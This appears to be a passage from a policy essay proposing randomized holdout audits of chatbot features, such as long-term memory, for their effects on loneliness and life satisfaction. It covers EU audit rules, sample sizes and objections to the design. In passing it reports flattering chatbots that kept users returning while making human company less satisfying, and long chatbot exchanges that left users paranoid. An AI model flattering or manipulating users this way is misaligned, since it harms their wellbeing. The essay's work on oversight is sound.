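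Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) reviewed the first 19 audits, published in late 2024, looking mainly at how auditors had checked the companies' transparency reports. The accountancy firm EY carried out nine. Most auditors relied heavily on the companies' internal documents and showed little sign of independent testing. X's auditor found that X gave researchers the legally required access to public data, although the Commission had accused X in preliminary charges of failing to do so. The audits still had some value, because auditors found material errors in nearly all the companies' transparency reports.

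The rules on independence are reasonable but incomplete. An auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for next year's contract. The first audit report on ChatGPT is not due until about the beginning of 2028, because the auditors have a year from the date the duties begin.

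Researchers may produce useful evidence sooner. The act lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study these risks, and lets others, including non-profits, use publicly accessible data from the service. Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* describes this as an attempt to generate evidence about possible threats to society. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using the provision to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for usage records or the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different groups different versions of a product. The European Board for Digital Services reports that some campaign groups want companies to publish such results. But A/B tests usually record clicks and return visits, so someone would still have to ask people whether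 they had become lonelier.

### Fixing the outcomes and the harm threshold

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million adult users in Britain, and its maker plans to let it remember everything a user has told it. This might make its advice more useful, or make it a more tempting substitute for friends. A regulator wants to know which before the feature becomes permanent.

The auditor would start by publishing a plan, which might name two main outcomes to measure six months after people get the feature: loneliness, to detect a change, and life satisfaction, to judge how much that change matters. Secondary outcomes could include how people felt the day before and how many hours they spent with others in person. Return visits should not count as a benefit. Ruan and colleagues report that the flattering chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made human company less satisfying, yet people were more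 likely to return to those chatbots.

The plan also needs a harm threshold. The "materiality threshold" in the EU's audit rules concerns errors large enough to change the auditor's conclusion, not harm large enough to matter to users. For life satisfaction, the auditor might choose a fall of 0.05 SD, or 0.09 points if the SD is 1.8. Few people would notice such a change in their own lives, but across all 10 million users it would be a loss valued at about £12 billion a year, using the Treasury's value for a WELLBY.

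The auditor should then clear the feature only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold, and find it harmful only if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval extends 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate, the possible results are as follows.

| Estimated effect on life satisfaction | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 SD | −0.045 to 0.025 | Cleared |
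| −0.03 SD | −0.065 to 0.005 | Unresolved |
| −0.09 SD | −0.125 to −0.055 | Harmful |

The interval for the middle result includes harm above the threshold, so the auditor would need more data, even though a company would probably describe the result, correctly, as "no significant effect". Without this rule, a company could pass by running a study too small to detect an effect.

### Drawing lots

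The auditor would invite a random sample of users, obtain their consent and survey them before randomly choosing who gets the new memory feature. The rest would form the holdout, the group kept for comparison. If people learned their group first, those in the holdout might be less willing to take part, and the groups would no longer be alike.

The company could instead stagger the launch, giving the feature to a new random group each month. Everyone would eventually get it, but the comparison would end when the last group received it, so the auditor would learn nothing about effects that take longer to appear.

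The test measures only the effect of the chatbot's memory. If the chatbot makes people lonelier even without the memory, it will do so in both groups, and comparing them won't reveal it. Ruan and colleagues point out that few chatbot trials include people who use no chatbot. The auditor could add a third group, paid to give up chatbots for a few months, as Zhao and colleagues paid people to do for two weeks. Only volunteers would join this group, so the auditor should recruit only people willing to give up chatbots, then draw lots to decide who does.

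### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. As in the calculations for national surveys, 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% level.

| Effect to detect | In points of life satisfaction | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 0.18 | 1,570 |
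| 0.05 SD | 0.09 | 6,270 |
| 0.02 SD | 0.036 | 39,200 |

Halving the effect size to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. With *d* set to the harm threshold, the same formula gives the sample needed to show that any harm from a harmless feature is below that threshold, so this audit needs 6,270 people in each group before any adjustments.

Surveying everyone at the start cuts the required sample to about 4,700 people per group, if their first and last answers correlate at 0.5. But if 30% of the holdout group switch to a rival chatbot with a similar memory, the difference between the groups shrinks to 70% of the true effect, and the requirement rises to 4,700 ÷ 0.7², or about 9,600. If a quarter of participants also stop answering, the auditor has to recruit 12,800 people per group.

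That is about 40 times as many people as Zhao and colleagues had in each group, but the two groups together would make up only about 0.26% of this chatbot's British users. With the same adjustments, detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take 80,000 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still manage that, but a start-up could not.

### Linking the answers to the records

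People are poor at remembering how long they spend on a chatbot, so the auditor would combine the survey with the company's usage records. For each participant, identified by a code instead of a name, the company would send daily data such as minutes of use and whether the chatbot's memory was switched on, but not the conversations. An outside body would run the survey by post, telephone or its own website, so that the company never saw anyone's answers. The survey would use the standard national questions and ask about wellbeing before mentioning AI.

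The records would show whether the holdout group had gone without the memory feature. But they shouldn't replace the randomly assigned groups, because people choose how much they use the feature.

The auditor must also keep surveying people who give up the chatbot. Suppose the memory feature lowers life satisfaction by 1 point for a tenth of the people who get it, who then cancel their accounts, and raises it by 0.1 points for everyone else. A survey of the remaining users would show a gain of 0.1 points. The average effect across everyone who got the feature is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 1), a loss of 0.01 points.

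Averages can also hide groups that fare badly, so the plan should list a few groups in advance, such as people under 25, people who live alone and people who were dissatisfied at the start. In a subgroup with a tenth of the participants, the auditor could detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or more, so a regulator who worried mainly about young people would have to pay to recruit more of them. The auditor should also report the share of people who rate their satisfaction from 0 to 4, because a few people might become much less satisfied.

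The outside body, which could be a university or a national statistical office, should keep the data and publish the results, whatever they are, on a date set at the start. To avoid the weakness in the EU system, the company could pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor. The company and the regulator would agree on the consequences of each possible result before anyone saw the data. An unresolved result might extend the trial, and a finding of harm might mean the memory stayed off unless a user switched it on.

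### What the holdout would miss

A holdout shows how people fare without a product in a world where everyone else has it. This comparison is very misleading for some products. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them have a chatbot that improves their applications. Sixty people with the chatbot get a job, compared with 40 without it. The trial shows that the chatbot raises a person's chance of a job from 40% to 60%. But employers fill 100 jobs either way, so the chatbot only changes who gets them.

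Harm can spread in the same way. If people with the new memory call their friends less often, some of those friends will be in the holdout or not use the chatbot at all. They would become lonelier too, so the trial would underestimate the damage.

An auditor could detect some of this by randomly assigning the chatbot to towns instead of people, and surveying residents whether or not they use it. This takes a larger sample. If 2% of the variation in life satisfaction lies between towns and 50 people answer in each, the design effect is 1 + (49 × 0.02), or about 2. The sample needed in each group would double from 6,270 people to about 12,400, spread over some 250 towns. The average effect would also be smaller, because many residents would never use the chatbot. A trial of this size is probably too much for a single feature, but it might be worthwhile for a government programme that gives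 every job seeker an AI adviser.

For most products, adding questions to national panel surveys would be more practical. The questions could cover how often people use AI, whether they use it for work, information or companionship, whether an employer uses it to manage them, and whether they have lost work to it. Surveys that interview every adult in a household could compare one partner's use with the other's loneliness. This would not establish causes as firmly as a holdout does, but it would cover people who appear in no company's records and provide measurements from before the next product arrives.

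### Objections to the audit

Linking a person's chatbot use to answers about depression or loneliness creates a sensitive record that could leak. The design limits this danger by leaving out conversations, asking for consent and splitting the data between two organisations. Havrda and Rakova also suggest secure multiparty computation, which lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Very private people will still refuse to take part, and they may be the ones who confide most in a chatbot. The auditor could at least compare the total usage of those who refused with that of those who agreed.

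Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. If surveying one person several times costs £20, the audit with 12,800 people in each group would cost about £500,000, and the version that can detect 0.02 SD would cost £3.2 million, plus staff. Companies already run A/B tests to see which features people return to, so they have many of the tools they would need. A small developer couldn't afford such an audit, which is a good reason to require one only above a certain number of users. But that would exempt small companion apps, even though their users may be at greater risk than those of a general assistant.

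Withholding a new feature from a holdout group can be fair when nobody knows whether the feature does more good than harm, since the people who get it may turn out to be worse off. A company that releases the feature to everyone at once is also experimenting on its users, but has no comparison group to learn from. This argument doesn't cover features that some people plainly need, so an auditor shouldn't take a reading aid from blind users or a crisis line link from anyone. An independent monitor should be able to stop the trial early if people in either group come to serious harm.

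People also disagree about what wellbeing is, and this objection is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete in a gym, who may be in considerable discomfort but proud of a personal record. A chatbot that pushes its users to apologise or to study might similarly lower their ratings of how happy they felt yesterday while improving their lives. Measuring several outcomes after six months helps with this, but it doesn't settle whether spiritual life belongs on the list, as Ruan and colleagues think, or who should decide. The disagreement matters less for an audit of harm than for a training target, because people with very different ideas of a good life mostly agree that loneliness and depression make life worse. If a chatbot made people more content but less independent, the auditor should report both results without claiming to know which matters more.

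Finally, a regulator might do better to count serious harm directly. Anderson and colleagues cite reports of users who became so paranoid during long exchanges with a chatbot that relatives or friends called emergency services. A survey of average wellbeing is a bad way to find such cases. Suppose a chatbot doubles the yearly rate of psychiatric emergencies among its users from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Ten million users would suffer 1,000 extra emergencies a year, but an auditor with 6,270 people in each group would expect about one case in the chatbot group and fewer than one in the holdout. Detecting the difference would take about 235,000 people in each group. Reports from hospitals and families, and reviews of flagged conversations, would reveal the problem much sooner.

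Incident reports would miss a chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier, because a slight increase in loneliness doesn't cause an emergency that someone would report. A regulator with money for only one method should probably choose incident reports for companion apps and products used by children, where the worst outcomes are severe. For a general assistant with tens of millions of users, a holdout is the better choice, because even an effect of 0.05 SD would add up to a very large gain or loss.
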